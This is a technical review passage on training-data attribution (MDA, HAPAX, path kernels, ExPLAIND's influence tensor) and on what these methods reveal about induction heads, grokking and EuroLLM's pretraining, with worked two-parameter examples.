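In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in its prompt, such as worked examples, without changing its parameters. Researchers have long suspected that induction heads make much of it possible, since both appear at about the same time in training. Chen and colleagues measured in-context learning as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the average loss on the first 50, so a more negative number means the model benefits more from context. This measure improved sooner when they duplicated the samples for induction heads and later when they deleted them. They call this direct causal evidence for the link but acknowledge that there may be hidden confounders.

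The experiment may be confounded because deleting a sample removes its gradient for every parameter in the network, not just those of the induction head. The sample may therefore have improved in-context learning through other components, which would make the data a common cause of both changes.

The measure itself also favours copying. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained models with HAPAX, a method that ignores the loss on every token an induction head could predict from an earlier repetition, which excluded 31.7% of tokens. After 5,000 steps, a one-billion-parameter model repeated random sequences with 13.3% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. A control model trained without the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens reached 93.5%, so having fewer tokens to learn from did not cause the drop.

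Şahin and colleagues then tested the models on 34 tasks in which the answer has to come from the model's own knowledge, such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo". At the end of training, the average accuracies were:

| Examples in the prompt | Ordinary training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| May include the correct answer by chance | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Never include the correct answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

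The HAPAX model learned these tasks at about the same time as the ordinary model, although it had fewer and weaker induction heads. Yet on a measure much like the one Chen and colleagues used, the HAPAX model seemed to get worse during training. When Şahin and colleagues restricted that measure to tokens that copying cannot predict, the ordinary model no longer showed a sudden improvement and did not differ significantly from the HAPAX model. Their main results come from one random seed per method, but they are enough to narrow the earlier claim. MDA found data that speeds up both the formation of induction heads and improvement on a measure that mostly reflects copying, which is only weak evidence about more abstract in-context learning.

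In the deletion experiments, removing a tenth of the samples in a short window of training only delayed the induction heads. HAPAX removed the reward for copying throughout training, which left the model with a lasting deficit.

### Behaviours without a known component

MDA requires a component whose function researchers already know how to measure. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) tried to relax this requirement. They studied how Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, refuses requests. They began with 75 features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of mostly inactive features that people can often label. They then fitted a linear equation that uses these features to predict how likely the model is to answer "I can't".

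For each of 200 fine-tuning examples, they took a single training step and estimated how the equation's coefficients would change. The method separates two ways an example can cause that change, by altering the features that a prompt activates and by altering the model's tendency to refuse when the features stay the same.

The equation is a weak substitute for the model. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it predicted refusals with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common response. On harmful prompts balanced between refusals and answers, it reached 63.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. An example's effect on the equation may therefore differ from its effect on the model. Still, when Habibi and colleagues removed examples that mainly affected unintended features and repeated the fine-tuning, accuracy was up to 4.5 percentage points higher than with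 all the examples.

### The cost of having no common theory

MDA ignores the curvature between a head and the rest of the network. This can cause double counting, as in the model f(x) = a·b·x from the first section. If we train it on examples A and B until the loss stops falling, with a and b staying equal, its output at x = 1 settles at 0.5, halfway between the two targets. Giving A a small extra weight ε then raises the output by 0.25ε, and a and b each account for half of the rise. But an influence function restricted to a treats b as fixed, so the whole adjustment falls on a, and A gets a score of 0.25 through a. Likewise, A gets 0.25 through b. The two scores sum to 0.5, twice the true effect.

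The scores for B are all too large by the same factor, so the ranking of the examples is still correct. This may partly explain why MDA works, since the retraining experiments used the scores only to select roughly the top tenth of the samples. In a real network, however, the error could differ between examples. The experiments do not show that the sizes of the scores are right, or that one could add up the scores of several heads to divide the credit for an example among them.

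The restriction also leaves out indirect effects. A sample that strengthens a previous-token head may help an induction head in a later layer, but a score computed only over the induction head's parameters will not include this. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the omission and argue that adding up effects along the whole path would make it unclear which head a sample had acted on. Retraining measures the total effect, both direct and indirect. The success of the retraining experiments therefore shows that the direct score is a useful predictor of the total effect, but not that the effect was mainly direct.

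The derivation also assumes that training has reached a minimum. Chen and colleagues applied the formula within the first 2,000 of Pythia's roughly 143,000 steps, while the models were still learning quickly. According to Hong and colleagues, the part of the curvature that the Gauss-Newton matrix omits is large early in training and shrinks later. Away from a minimum, the formula estimates the constrained response that Bae and colleagues identified, not the effect of retraining. An MDA score is therefore best read as a prediction of the effect of a small change at one point in training.

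Retraining shows that these local predictions were good enough to choose samples that changed the course of training over hundreds of steps. This is evidence against the pessimism of Grosse and colleagues, at least for two simple kinds of head in models with up to 160 million parameters. We cannot tell how much the influence function's approximate Hessian contributed, because Chen and colleagues did not compare MDA with a plain product of gradients, as in TracIn, restricted to the same head.

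Finally, the chosen window excludes data that may have mattered. In Pythia-14M, Chen and colleagues analysed the induction head from step 1,000 onwards but the previous-token head from step 0. Most of the data that helped form the previous-token head therefore received no score for the induction head, which depends on it.

The scores within a window are also weak evidence about timing. Chen and colleagues found high-scoring samples spread evenly over the training steps and inferred that induction heads form through steady accumulation. But their published algorithm scores every sample with one fixed set of parameters, so if the data is well shuffled, high-scoring samples will be spread evenly no matter when the head forms.

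Chen and colleagues obtained better evidence by replacing the high-scoring samples in steps 1,400 to 1,500 with high-scoring samples from earlier or later steps. These substitutes all worked better than random samples, by more than three standard errors. The high-scoring samples were thus largely interchangeable, but the same sample could still have a different effect at step 1,000 than at step 1,900. Measuring that difference would require gradients from the steps at which the model used the sample.

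## An exact account of one training run by step, parameter and example

To find out how a training example's effect depends on when the model saw it, researchers need gradients from the steps that used it. A path kernel combines these gradients into a measure of similarity between a training example and a test input. At each step, researchers multiply the gradient of the model's output on the test input by the gradient of its output on the training example, parameter by parameter, and add up the products. If the total is large and positive, a parameter change that raises one output also raises the other. The path kernel is the sum of these totals over all of training.

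ExPLAIND (Exact Path-Level Attribution Integrating Network and Data), a framework by Eichin and colleagues, uses this idea to divide a prediction among training steps, parameters and training examples at once. Unlike the combinations in the previous section, it gets all of its scores from one equation.

### From an approximate kernel to an exact one

A kernel machine makes a prediction by comparing a new input x with every training example xᵢ:

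prediction = b + a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + …

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, proved that a model trained by gradient descent, whatever its architecture, has an output of roughly Σᵢ aᵢK(x, xᵢ) + b for an input x. Each training example xᵢ contributes its own term to the sum. The path kernel K measures the similarity of two inputs, aᵢ is the example's weight, and b is a constant. An example has a high weight if its loss was sensitive to the model's output during training.

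The proof assumes that the learning rate shrinks towards zero, so that the parameters follow a smooth curve. In real training they move in jumps, and the two-parameter model f(x) = a·b·x shows the resulting error. The test input and both training examples have x = 1, where the gradient of the output starts at 0.5 for each parameter. The kernel between the test input and either example is therefore 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Each example's contribution is the kernel multiplied by the learning rate (0.5) and by the target minus the output, which is 0.75 for A and −0.25 for B. The contributions are 0.1875 and −0.0625, which add up to 0.125, but the output rose by 0.1406. The estimate is too low because the gradient for each parameter grew from 0.5 to 0.625 during the step. At a learning rate of 0.005, the shortfall would be only about 0.1%.

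Domingos expected the approximation to be good in practice, because training is unstable at high learning rates, but left open what happens when the steps are not small. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, found that the step sizes used in practice introduce significant error. They derived a version that is exact for steps of any size. It takes the training gradient at the start of the step, because the training program computed it there, and averages the test gradient along the straight line from the old parameters to the new ones. In the two-parameter model this average is 0.5625, which raises the kernel to 2 × 0.5625 × 0.5 = 0.5625. The contributions become 0.2109 for A and −0.0703 for B, which add up to the true 0.1406.

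To test the result, Bell and colleagues trained a small network to separate three clusters of random points. When they averaged the test gradient over 100 points along each line, the kernel reproduced the network's outputs to within rounding error. They then trained an image classifier on handwritten digits. Using a single test gradient per step, as in earlier work, did not reproduce this network's predictions accurately, but averaging over 200 points did.

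The result may not be a kernel machine in the strict sense. In an ordinary kernel machine the weights do not depend on the new input, but in Domingos's version they do. *The Quantum Path Kernel* (2022) describes it as a matter of discussion whether such models form a broader class. The exact version gives a separate kernel machine for each training step. These combine into one only if the slope of the loss with respect to the output stays constant, and Bell and colleagues show that it does for classifiers whose outputs are log-probabilities. With squared error, as in the two-parameter model, the slope changes as the model learns. The exact kernel also has to treat an input differently depending on whether it is a training example or a test input.

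Attribution does not depend on the answer, because the contributions sum to the prediction either way. The answer does affect Domingos's broader conclusion that deep networks predict by matching new inputs against stored examples, and that knowing this makes them much easier to interpret. The similarity between examples is computed from gradients at parameters that training produced, so it is partly something the network learned. In the experiment with three clusters, the kernel values were not proportional to the distance between points, and Bell and colleagues concluded that most contributions reflect an overall change in the network's internal representation. A weighted sum over examples therefore does not explain how that representation works.

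### Deriving the decomposition for AdamW

Bell and colleagues used plain gradient descent on the whole training set at every step. Eichin and colleagues extended the result to AdamW, to training in batches and to learning rates that change over time. Let f(θ) be the model's output on a test input when its parameters are θ, and let θₛ be the parameters just before step s. The derivation has five stages:

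1. Join the parameters before and after the step by a straight line, θₛ(t) = θₛ + t(θₛ₊₁ − θₛ), where t runs from 0 to 1.
2. Apply the chain rule. As t increases, the output changes at the rate ∇f(θₛ(t))·(θₛ₊₁ − θₛ).
3. Integrate from t = 0 to t = 1. The change in the output over the step is f(θₛ₊₁) − f(θₛ) = Tₛ·(θₛ₊₁ − θₛ), where Tₛ is the average of ∇f(θₛ(t)) along the line.
4. Substitute the AdamW update, which is a sum of one part for each training example and one part for weight decay: θₛ₊₁ − θₛ = −(Gₛ(1) + Gₛ(2) + …) − Rₛ.
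5. Add up the changes over all the steps. The intermediate outputs cancel, which leaves

final output = initial output − Σₛ Σₖ Tₛ·Gₛ(k) − Σₛ Tₛ·Rₛ.

The first three stages would hold for any sequence of parameters, and only the fourth depends on the training algorithm. The theorem requires the output to be a smooth function of the parameters, but many networks have kinks where the slope jumps. At these kinks, the researchers follow the usual practice of assigning a suitable value to the slope.

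The test-side term Tₛ measures how sensitive the output on the test input was to each parameter during the step. The examples in the batch affect it only through the path the parameters took.

The training-side term Gₛ(k) is the part of the parameters' movement at step s that comes from training example k:

Gₛ(k) = Σᵢ αₛ,ᵢ · wᵢ,ₖ · ∇ℓ(θᵢ, k) / (√v̂ₛ₊₁ + ε), with αₛ,ᵢ = αₛ(1 − β₁)β₁ˢ⁻ⁱ / (1 − β₁ˢ⁺¹).

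The sum runs over every step i, up to and including s, whose batch contained the example. In this formula:

- ∇ℓ(θᵢ, k) is the gradient of the loss on the example at step i, and wᵢ,ₖ is the example's weight in that batch;
- αₛ is the learning rate at step s, and β₁ sets how slowly the optimiser forgets earlier gradients;
- v̂ₛ₊₁ is a running average of squared gradients, which AdamW uses to rescale each parameter's movement, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

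Suppose β₁ is 0.9, a common setting, and the learning rate and the rescaling stay constant. Well into training, a gradient then has 10% of its total effect on the parameters in its own step, 9% in the next and 8.1% in the one after that. Just over half of the effect has occurred after seven steps. Each score is assigned to the step at which the parameters moved, so an example can receive credit at a step whose batch did not include it.

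The weight-decay term is Rₛ = αₛλθₛ, where λ is the strength of the decay. It shrinks each parameter in proportion to its size and is not attributed to any training example. If we add weight decay with λ = 0.1 to the two-parameter model, the decay subtracts 0.025 from each parameter in the step, so each ends at 0.6 instead of 0.625. The output rises by 0.11, to which A contributes 0.2063, B contributes −0.0688 and the decay contributes −0.0275.

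### The influence tensor

Each product Tₛ·Gₛ(k) is a sum over the parameters. A path kernel keeps only this sum, but Eichin and colleagues keep every term. The influence score of training example k through parameter i at step s is the i-th entry of Tₛ multiplied by the i-th entry of Gₛ(k). A model may have several outputs, and researchers may want to explain many test inputs, so each score has five labels: step, parameter, training example, test input and output. The influence tensor is the table of all these scores. Weight decay has a separate table with no label for training examples.

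Since the scores add up, a researcher can sum over whichever labels are not of interest:

| Question | Keep separate | Sum over |
|---|---|---|
| Which parameters contributed to this output? | Parameters | Steps and training examples |
| Which training examples contributed? | Training examples | Steps and parameters |
| When did the model acquire this output? | Steps | Parameters and training examples |
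| Which examples acted through one layer, and when? | Training examples and steps | The parameters of that layer |

The published formula subtracts the influences from the initial output, so a positive influence lowers the output. The scores given here for the two-parameter model have the opposite sign, so a positive score raises the output. To measure a layer's importance across many test inputs, Eichin and colleagues first sum its influences for each input and output, then add the absolute values of those sums. Without the absolute values, a layer that raised some outputs and lowered others could appear unimportant.

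The same derivation works for any smooth function of the output, such as the loss or the margin between two classes. If we apply it to the loss and sum over training examples, we get scores like those of Loss Change Allocation, with weight decay kept separate. TracIn is close to the data-level version, except that it takes the test gradient at a single point and ignores momentum.

The derivation also works for activations inside the network, so in principle one could divide an attention head's activation among the training examples that shaped it. The resulting scores would include effects on earlier layers, which Mechanistic Data Attribution leaves out. But Eichin and colleagues did not test this, and they leave to future work whether their framework can identify circuits.

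### The two-parameter model

For the two-parameter model, the influence tensor has four scores for the output at x = 1, since there is only one step. The average test gradient is 0.5625 for each parameter. Example A moved each parameter by 0.1875 and example B moved each by −0.0625, so the scores are:

| | Through a | Through b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example A | 0.1055 | 0.1055 | 0.2109 |
| Example B | −0.0352 | −0.0352 | −0.0703 |
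| Sum | 0.0703 | 0.0703 | 0.1406 |

The four scores add up to the change in the output. The totals for A and B differ from the effects that retraining would show (0.1992 and −0.0820) because each of those effects includes the whole interaction of −0.0234, while the decomposition gives half of it to each example. Averaging along the straight line splits the interaction equally because both examples' contributions grow at the same rate as t goes from 0 to 1.

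A's score of 0.2109 is halfway between the effect of adding A to an empty dataset (0.2227) and the effect of adding it after B (0.1992), so the scores here equal the Shapley values. They are equal because there is only one step and the output is a quadratic function of the parameters. The equality does not hold in general.

Each parameter's total also differs from the effect of intervening on that parameter. Resetting a to its starting value lowers the output by 0.0781, whereas a's total is 0.0703. The difference is half of 0.125 × 0.125, the part of the output that exists only because both parameters changed. Setting a to zero lowers the output by 0.3906, more than five times a's total.

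The split is equal because the chosen path is a straight line. Bell and colleagues note that changing one parameter at a time, along a Manhattan-distance path, is equally valid and gives the same outputs. If a changes first, a receives 0.0625 and b receives 0.0781. These values swap if b changes first. All three paths give a total of 0.1406, so the exact sum is no reason to prefer the straight line. The straight line's advantage is that it treats the parameters alike.

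### How well the scores reproduce a model

Eichin and colleagues first checked whether the scores add up in practice, since a computer can only approximate the average test gradient. They trained three small networks and compared each network's predicted classes with those predicted by the summed scores, using test gradients at 10 points along each line and then at 100.

| Network and task | Training steps | Same class, 10 points | Same class, 100 points |
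|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, telling cats from dogs | about 470 | 99.7% | 100% |
| Small image classifier, handwritten digits | 20 | 99.8% | 100% |
| One-layer transformer, addition modulo 113 | 1,939 | 74.8% | 100% |

With 100 points, the predicted probabilities were also almost identical. The transformer needed the finer average, possibly because it trained for longer and small errors had more steps to accumulate.

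In a second experiment, Eichin and colleagues tested whether the scores identify important parameters. They ranked the parameters of a small image classifier by score and set all but the highest to zero, leaving the output layer unchanged. They compared this with an established method from 2017 that removes small weights and retrains the network after each round. With between 70% and 99% of the parameters removed, the two methods were about equally accurate, although ExPLAIND involved no retraining. The output probabilities of its pruned networks were also closer to those of the original network.

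The accuracy result is good evidence that the scores help identify which parameters the network needs. The closeness to the original network is weaker evidence, because the older method changes the network's behaviour each time it retrains. Comparing ExPLAIND with other methods that don't retrain the network would show more clearly how much its scores contribute. The test depends mainly on how the scores rank the parameters, so it does not show that a parameter with twice the score matters twice as much.

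### Predicting the effects of removing data

The scores predicted less well what happens when researchers remove training data. Eichin and colleagues summed the scores over steps and parameters to score each training example, then tested these totals with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the correlation between predicted and retrained outputs. For the network that tells cats from dogs, they retrained on random halves of the data. ExPLAIND had an LDS of 0.06, while TracIn and a single-model version of TRAK each had 0.05. All three values are close to zero, so none of the methods was useful here and the difference between them means little.

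ExPLAIND retrained the digit classifier on 1,000 random subsets at each of six sizes, from 50% to 99.9% of the data. Its method performed about as well as TracIn at most sizes, and TRAK was ahead of both at every size except the largest, where ExPLAIND did best. The paper calls this largest size the leave-one-out setting, although it leaves out about five of the 5,120 training images. ExPLAIND's lead at this size is weak evidence, because random seeds add so much noise to tests that remove few images.

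Given these results, someone who only wants to predict the effect of removing data has little reason to prefer ExPLAIND. It adds a way to divide each example's score among parameters and steps, but the LDS does not test that division.

### Cost

The full influence tensor is far too large to store for most models. A network with a million parameters that trains for 1,000 steps on 10,000 examples would have 10 trillion scores for one output on one test input. Storing them at four bytes each would take 40 terabytes.

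Researchers therefore have to decide in advance which labels they need. If they want scores for parameters and steps but not for single examples, they can add up the training gradients before multiplying them by the test gradient. This gives exactly the same totals with much less computation.

Eichin and colleagues also trained the digit classifier for five times as long and ranked the training steps by how much each changed the loss on a separate batch of images. They could discard the lowest-ranked 40% of steps, and the remaining scores still predicted nearly the same classes as the full network. The sum over the remaining steps is no longer exact, although each step is still exact for the change within it. Agreement on the predicted class also does not show that the ranking of training examples stayed the same.

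Saving fewer checkpoints causes another problem with AdamW. Each checkpoint contains the optimiser's running average of past gradients, but does not separate it by training example. The researchers can measure the total effect of this average, but can only estimate how much of that effect came from any one example, by assuming that the example's gradient faded at the usual rate.

On the digit classifier, data-level scores took 170 seconds to compute, compared with 114 for TRAK and 100 for TracIn. In the more detailed experiments, one full set of scores took about 20 hours on an H200, a high-end graphics processor. All the training and retraining took less than five hours on part of an older processor. Eichin and colleagues write that the computation required is often comparable to a single training run, but these figures suggest that it can be several times greater. They acknowledge that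 the overhead can be substantial even with both shortcuts.

### What an exact sum does not explain

A perfect reconstruction confirms that the derivation and the code are correct, but it can't show that the scores are a good explanation. The theorem holds for any network trained with AdamW, including one that has learned nothing useful. Many other sets of scores would also add up to the prediction. For example, we could divide the total change equally among all the training examples, but we would learn nothing about the examples. Evidence for the scores has to come from other tests, such as the pruning experiment.

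The scores also describe a single run, so an example's score could change with a different seed. They are better suited to explaining one model's answer than to supporting general claims about what models learn from a dataset. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2026) instead estimate influence in a way that allows for randomness in training. They report that their method reliably detects poisoned examples in the data used to fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B.

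A more basic limitation is that the decomposition takes every training gradient as given. When one example changes the parameters, it also changes the gradients that other examples produce later, and it receives no credit for that. A second training step in the two-parameter model shows how large this effect can be:

| | Score, step 1 | Score, step 2 | Total score | Effect by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
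| Example A | 0.2109 | 0.2511 | 0.4620 | 0.3242 |
| Example B | −0.0703 | −0.1609 | −0.2312 | −0.2740 |
| Sum | 0.1406 | 0.0901 | 0.2307 | 0.0502 |

The total scores again add up to the change in the output, from 0.25 to 0.4807. But in the second step B lowers each parameter by 0.1221, compared with only 0.0419 in a run without A. This is because A raised the output in the first step, which moved it further from B's target of zero and gave B a larger gradient. About two-thirds of the decrease B causes in the second step is therefore due to A, but all of it counts towards B's score. Retraining without A also removes this extra decrease, which is the main reason the effect of A is so much smaller than its score. Unlike these scores, MAGIC's include such effects on later gradients.

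With AdamW, an example's score can differ from the effect of removing it even within a single step. AdamW divides the gradient by a running average that depends on all the examples in the batch, and the decomposition treats that average as fixed. In the first step, the division leaves only the sign of the total gradient, so every parameter moves by almost exactly the learning rate. If we train the two-parameter model for one step with AdamW, at a learning rate of 0.125 and without weight decay, both parameters move to 0.625. The four scores are the same as under plain gradient descent, with a total of −0.0703 for B. Without B, the total gradient is larger but has the same sign, so the parameters still move to 0.625. Removing B therefore doesn't change the model, even though B has a negative score.

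Eichin and colleagues warn that reading their scores as causal claims could lead to misguided policy decisions, but they take the pruning results as a sign that the scores can predict some effects of intervention. This defence is reasonable for parameters but less convincing for training data, especially since they also suggest that such attribution could help to compensate the creators of influential data. In the AdamW example, a payment scheme based on the scores would penalise the owner of B for an example that made no difference. The scheme could still be defended, but on grounds of fairness rather than what the example changed.

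They argue that the LDS results are weak because the LDS measures influence on the average training run, while their scores are specific to one run. This probably explains some of the gap. But researchers can test predictions about one run by fixing the seed, as Ilyas and Engstrom did with MAGIC. The two-parameter model has no randomness, and its scores still differ from the effects of retraining.

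## What the exact account found in grokking and in EuroLLM's pretraining

Eichin and colleagues used their scores to study two training runs, one of a tiny network that learned to add and one of EuroLLM-1.7B, a multilingual language model. In both, they mainly wanted to know when each layer contributed to what the network learned. The scores can suggest an answer, but confirming it requires an intervention, and only the study of the small network included one.

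### Grokking on modular addition

The small network adds two numbers modulo 113, giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 100 + 20 gives 7. Researchers often study grokking on this task because a network can memorise its training examples long before it can add pairs it has not seen.

Eichin and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 4,000 pairs of numbers and tested it on 2,000 others. The model has an embedding, which turns each number into a list of 64 values, then an attention layer, an MLP made of two linear layers, and a decoder, which gives each possible answer a score. By about step 800, training accuracy was nearly perfect, but test accuracy was still close to zero. Test accuracy then rose, reaching 100% at step 1,939, when the researchers stopped training.

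The best-known explanation of grokking on this task comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They worked out the algorithm that a similar network had learned. The network treats each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. For a frequency k, the angle of a is wa, where w = 2πk/113. The attention and MLP layers combine the two inputs using

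cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

and a matching formula for the sine. The network then scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct.

The network used five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which separate the answers much better than one slow wave could. With k = 1 alone, the correct answer would score 1 and an answer that is off by one would score 0.998. If the five waves count equally, those scores become 5 and −1.97. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the outputs, the loss rose significantly. Removing everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%.

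Knowing the algorithm allowed them to track its development. They measured how much the network's training loss would rise without the five frequencies, and how well the network would do with only those frequencies. They identified three phases:

1. In memorisation (steps 0 to 1,400), the network learns the training examples without using the five frequencies.
2. In circuit formation (steps 1,400 to 9,400), the training and test losses stay flat, but the network comes to depend on the five frequencies.
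3. In cleanup (steps 9,400 to 14,000), weight decay removes the memorised answers and the test loss suddenly drops.

On this account, the network builds the general algorithm before its test accuracy jumps. Some form of regularisation, such as weight decay, seems to be essential, since the networks did not grok without it.

### Which layers mattered, and when

Unlike the measures Nanda and colleagues used, the influence scores can be computed without knowing the final algorithm. Eichin and colleagues added up the scores for each layer at each step, keeping the effect of weight decay separate. The decoder had the most influence during memorisation. The influence of the attention and linear layers peaked next, and then the decoder's peaked again. The embedding began to matter only around this time, and its influence rose slightly until the end of training while every other layer's fell. Weight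 decay acted mainly on the embedding and the decoder, and in the final phase it outweighed the influence of the training examples.

They concluded that the middle layers build a general representation after memorisation, and that test accuracy jumps when the embedding and decoder align with it. This would refine the account of the cleanup phase, because the outer layers would be learning to use the new representation as well as losing the memorised answers.

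The comparison with the earlier phases is loose, because the two networks trained under different conditions:

| | Nanda and colleagues | Eichin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Values per number in the embedding | 128 | 64 |
| Strength of weight decay | 1 | 4 |
| Training examples | about 3,800 | 4,000 |
| Share of all possible pairs | 30% | just over 60% |
| Steps until test accuracy was near 100% | about 10,000 | 1,939 |
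| Total steps | 40,000 | 1,939 |

Weight decay dominates the final phase in the newer study, possibly in part because it was set high. That study ends as soon as test accuracy reaches 100%, so it would miss any cleanup that continued afterwards. The layer scores come from a single run, and another seed might change the order of the peaks.

### The cyclic pattern in the training examples

Loss Change Allocation could have produced a similar timeline of layers, but scores for individual training examples provide more detail. Eichin and colleagues calculated how much each training example influenced each test prediction through the decoder, over 50 steps at a time, and sorted the examples by the sum of their two numbers. After memorisation, the sorted scores formed stripes, because a training example strongly influenced predictions whose answers differed from its own by a multiple of about 2.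 The stripes moved further apart as training continued.

They also compared test examples by the similarity of their influence scores. Late in training, this similarity roughly followed a wave that repeats every 113, highest for examples with the same answer and lowest for those whose answers were about half a circle apart. This analysis uses all three perspectives, since it shows how training examples acted through one layer in one period of training. They found this circular structure without assuming the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described, although that work presumably suggested sorting the examples by sum.

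The evidence for one dominant wave is weaker than it looks. Eichin and colleagues fitted the similarities with waves of every whole-number period from 2 to 113. The wave with period 113 had a coefficient of 0.112, and the next largest coefficient was 0.008. But 113 is prime, so every other wave that repeats exactly modulo 113 has a fractional period. One of the five waves in the earlier network, for example, has a period of 113/52, or about 2.17. The fit did not include such waves, so it cannot show that they were absent. The network probably used some of them, because a wave with period 113 barely distinguishes neighbouring answers.

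### The transplant test

To test whether the middle layers caused the generalisation, Eichin and colleagues copied the attention layer and the first linear layer from the fully trained network into a new one, gave all the other layers random values, and trained the result. The new network generalised within 200 steps and skipped memorisation. Copying the attention layer alone had the same effect. Layers taken 400 steps before the end of the original run, at step 1,539, also led to rapid generalisation but slightly lower final accuracy.

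They also did the reverse, inserting the final embedding, second linear layer and decoder into earlier checkpoints. This improved accuracy by more than 15%, while other combinations of layers reduced it. The earlier checkpoints evidently already had useful middle layers, but their outer layers could not yet make full use of them.

The causal claim depends on these interventions. The influence scores helped the researchers decide which layers to move, but the scores could have been the same if the changes in the middle layers were a side effect of something else. The transplants show that trained middle layers are enough for a new network to generalise quickly, but not that generalisation has to begin there.

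*Let Me Grok for You* (2025) describes a method that first trains a small, weak network and then copies its embedding into a larger one. The larger network then improved steadily on modular addition, with no sudden jump. The method removed the delay in both transformers and simpler networks without attention. This suggests that a useful representation can shorten the delay even when it is transplanted at the input rather than into the middle layers.

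### Rival accounts of the delay

*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) lists several older explanations of grokking. In one, a small part of the network gradually takes over from the rest. In another, the network settles on the general solution because it produces strong outputs with smaller parameters, which weight decay favours. Eichin and colleagues see their results as consistent with this second explanation, because weight decay became more influential once the general representation had formed.

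*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) proposes that weight decay shrinks the network's parameters exponentially, from their size after memorisation to the smaller size of the general solution. The delay before generalisation should therefore grow with the logarithm of the ratio between these sizes. For multiplication modulo 97, the measure of size after memorisation was about 9,600, compared with 3,900 for addition, and multiplication's delay was about 3.5 times as long. On another task, where the network did not memorise first, there was no delay.

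This theory is compatible with the transplant results. The size of the parameters could determine how long a network takes to leave a memorised solution, while transplanted layers let it avoid memorising at all. But the theory doesn't require a separate phase in which the layers align.

*Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (2025) attributes the delay in grokking to the embedding. MLPs without an embedding could often learn modular addition without the delay, and adding an embedding produced it. This fits the scores, in which the embedding's influence rises late. It suggests that the embedding itself may slow the network's generalisation, whereas Eichin and colleagues emphasise the middle layers that the embedding has to align with.

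Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct comparison in *Two Speeds of Learning*, which also studies addition modulo 113. They divided each network into a readout (the final linear layer) and an encoder (everything before it). To measure the quality of the encoder's representation, they projected it onto random subspaces and found how many dimensions they needed to keep the answers separable, with fewer dimensions indicating a better representation.

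Across three tasks, this number was falling before test accuracy began to rise. Depending on the task and network, 5% to 50% of the total improvement on test examples came in this early period. Meanwhile, the readout was learning in a direction that suited the training examples much better than the test examples. This bias faded as the networks generalised, and it was much smaller in comparison networks that did not grok.

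Both studies find that the final layer fits the training examples first and that a general representation develops before test accuracy jumps. They differ on how sharply training divides into phases. Chou and colleagues describe two processes that run throughout training at different speeds, with no sudden switch to learning representations. But their encoder includes both the embedding and the middle layers, so their measurements cannot show whether one aligned with the other.

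Chou and colleagues also warn against drawing general lessons from networks deliberately made to grok. In one published example on handwritten digits, researchers had multiplied the starting parameters by more than four and used only 1,000 of 60,000 training images. The representation got worse before test accuracy rose, and the delay in that rise disappeared under ordinary training. Modular addition did not show this problem, but Eichin and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold for larger networks and harder tasks.

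### EuroLLM's pretraining

EuroLLM-1.7B is a much larger test. Martins, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *EuroLLM*, report that it trained on 4 trillion tokens, in batches of 3,072 sequences with 4,096 tokens each. This works out to about 318,000 steps. Eichin and colleagues had 37 checkpoints from the first training phase and did not have the original batches, so they simulated one step at each checkpoint:

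1. They drew a batch of 3,072 sequences in 35 languages, with the same composition as the original batches.
2. They updated the checkpoint once on this batch.
3. They measured the change in loss on a separate batch that the model had not seen.
4. They divided this change among the parameters, averaging the gradient over 100 points between the old and new values.

The calculation took about 15 minutes per checkpoint on one H100 graphics processor. The simulated updates changed the loss by −0.000605 on average, and the scores reproduced these changes with an average error of 0.0000000446, or less than 0.01% of the average change. The method is therefore numerically accurate on a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

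Until about step 60,000, most of the fall in loss came through the MLP layers, at first those near the input and then those near the output. After that, the attention layers contributed more, and influence shifted towards the middle and lower layers. Weight decay on the output embeddings, which convert the model's final representation into scores for each token, lowered the loss before step 60,000 and raised it afterwards. Eichin and colleagues suggest that the model first builds representations in its MLP layers and later learns to combine information from different parts of a text.

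The early lead of the MLP layers may partly reflect their size. The dimensions that Martins and colleagues give imply about 34.6 million MLP parameters and 12.6 million attention parameters per layer. Summing scores over a larger group can produce a larger total even if its parameters individually matter no more. Size cannot explain the later shift to attention, because the number of parameters stayed the same.

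The end of learning-rate warmup and the change in the training data mixture also look unlikely to explain the shift at step 60,000. That step is about 19% of the way through training, while warmup ended at 10% and the mixture changed only in the last 10%.

### Why these scores do not explain the original run

The exact decomposition requires each step to start where the previous one ended, but after each simulated step, the researchers moved to a checkpoint that the model had reached through many other updates. *EuroLLM-9B* (2025), which describes a larger model in the same family, counts the first 90% of training as the first phase. If the same division applies to the smaller model, the 37 simulated steps represent about one in every 7,700 steps.

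Together, the simulated updates lowered the loss by only about 0.022. The loss must have fallen by far more over the real run, since a model that guesses evenly among EuroLLM's 128,000 possible tokens has a loss of 11.8. The tiny reconstruction error applies to each simulated update, not to the training between checkpoints.

The scores therefore describe how the model would respond to a fresh batch at different points in training. They are useful for comparing checkpoints, and a consistent change in the response may well reflect a change in the original run. But a layer that lowers the loss after one new update could have contributed differently over the thousands of updates the researchers did not observe.

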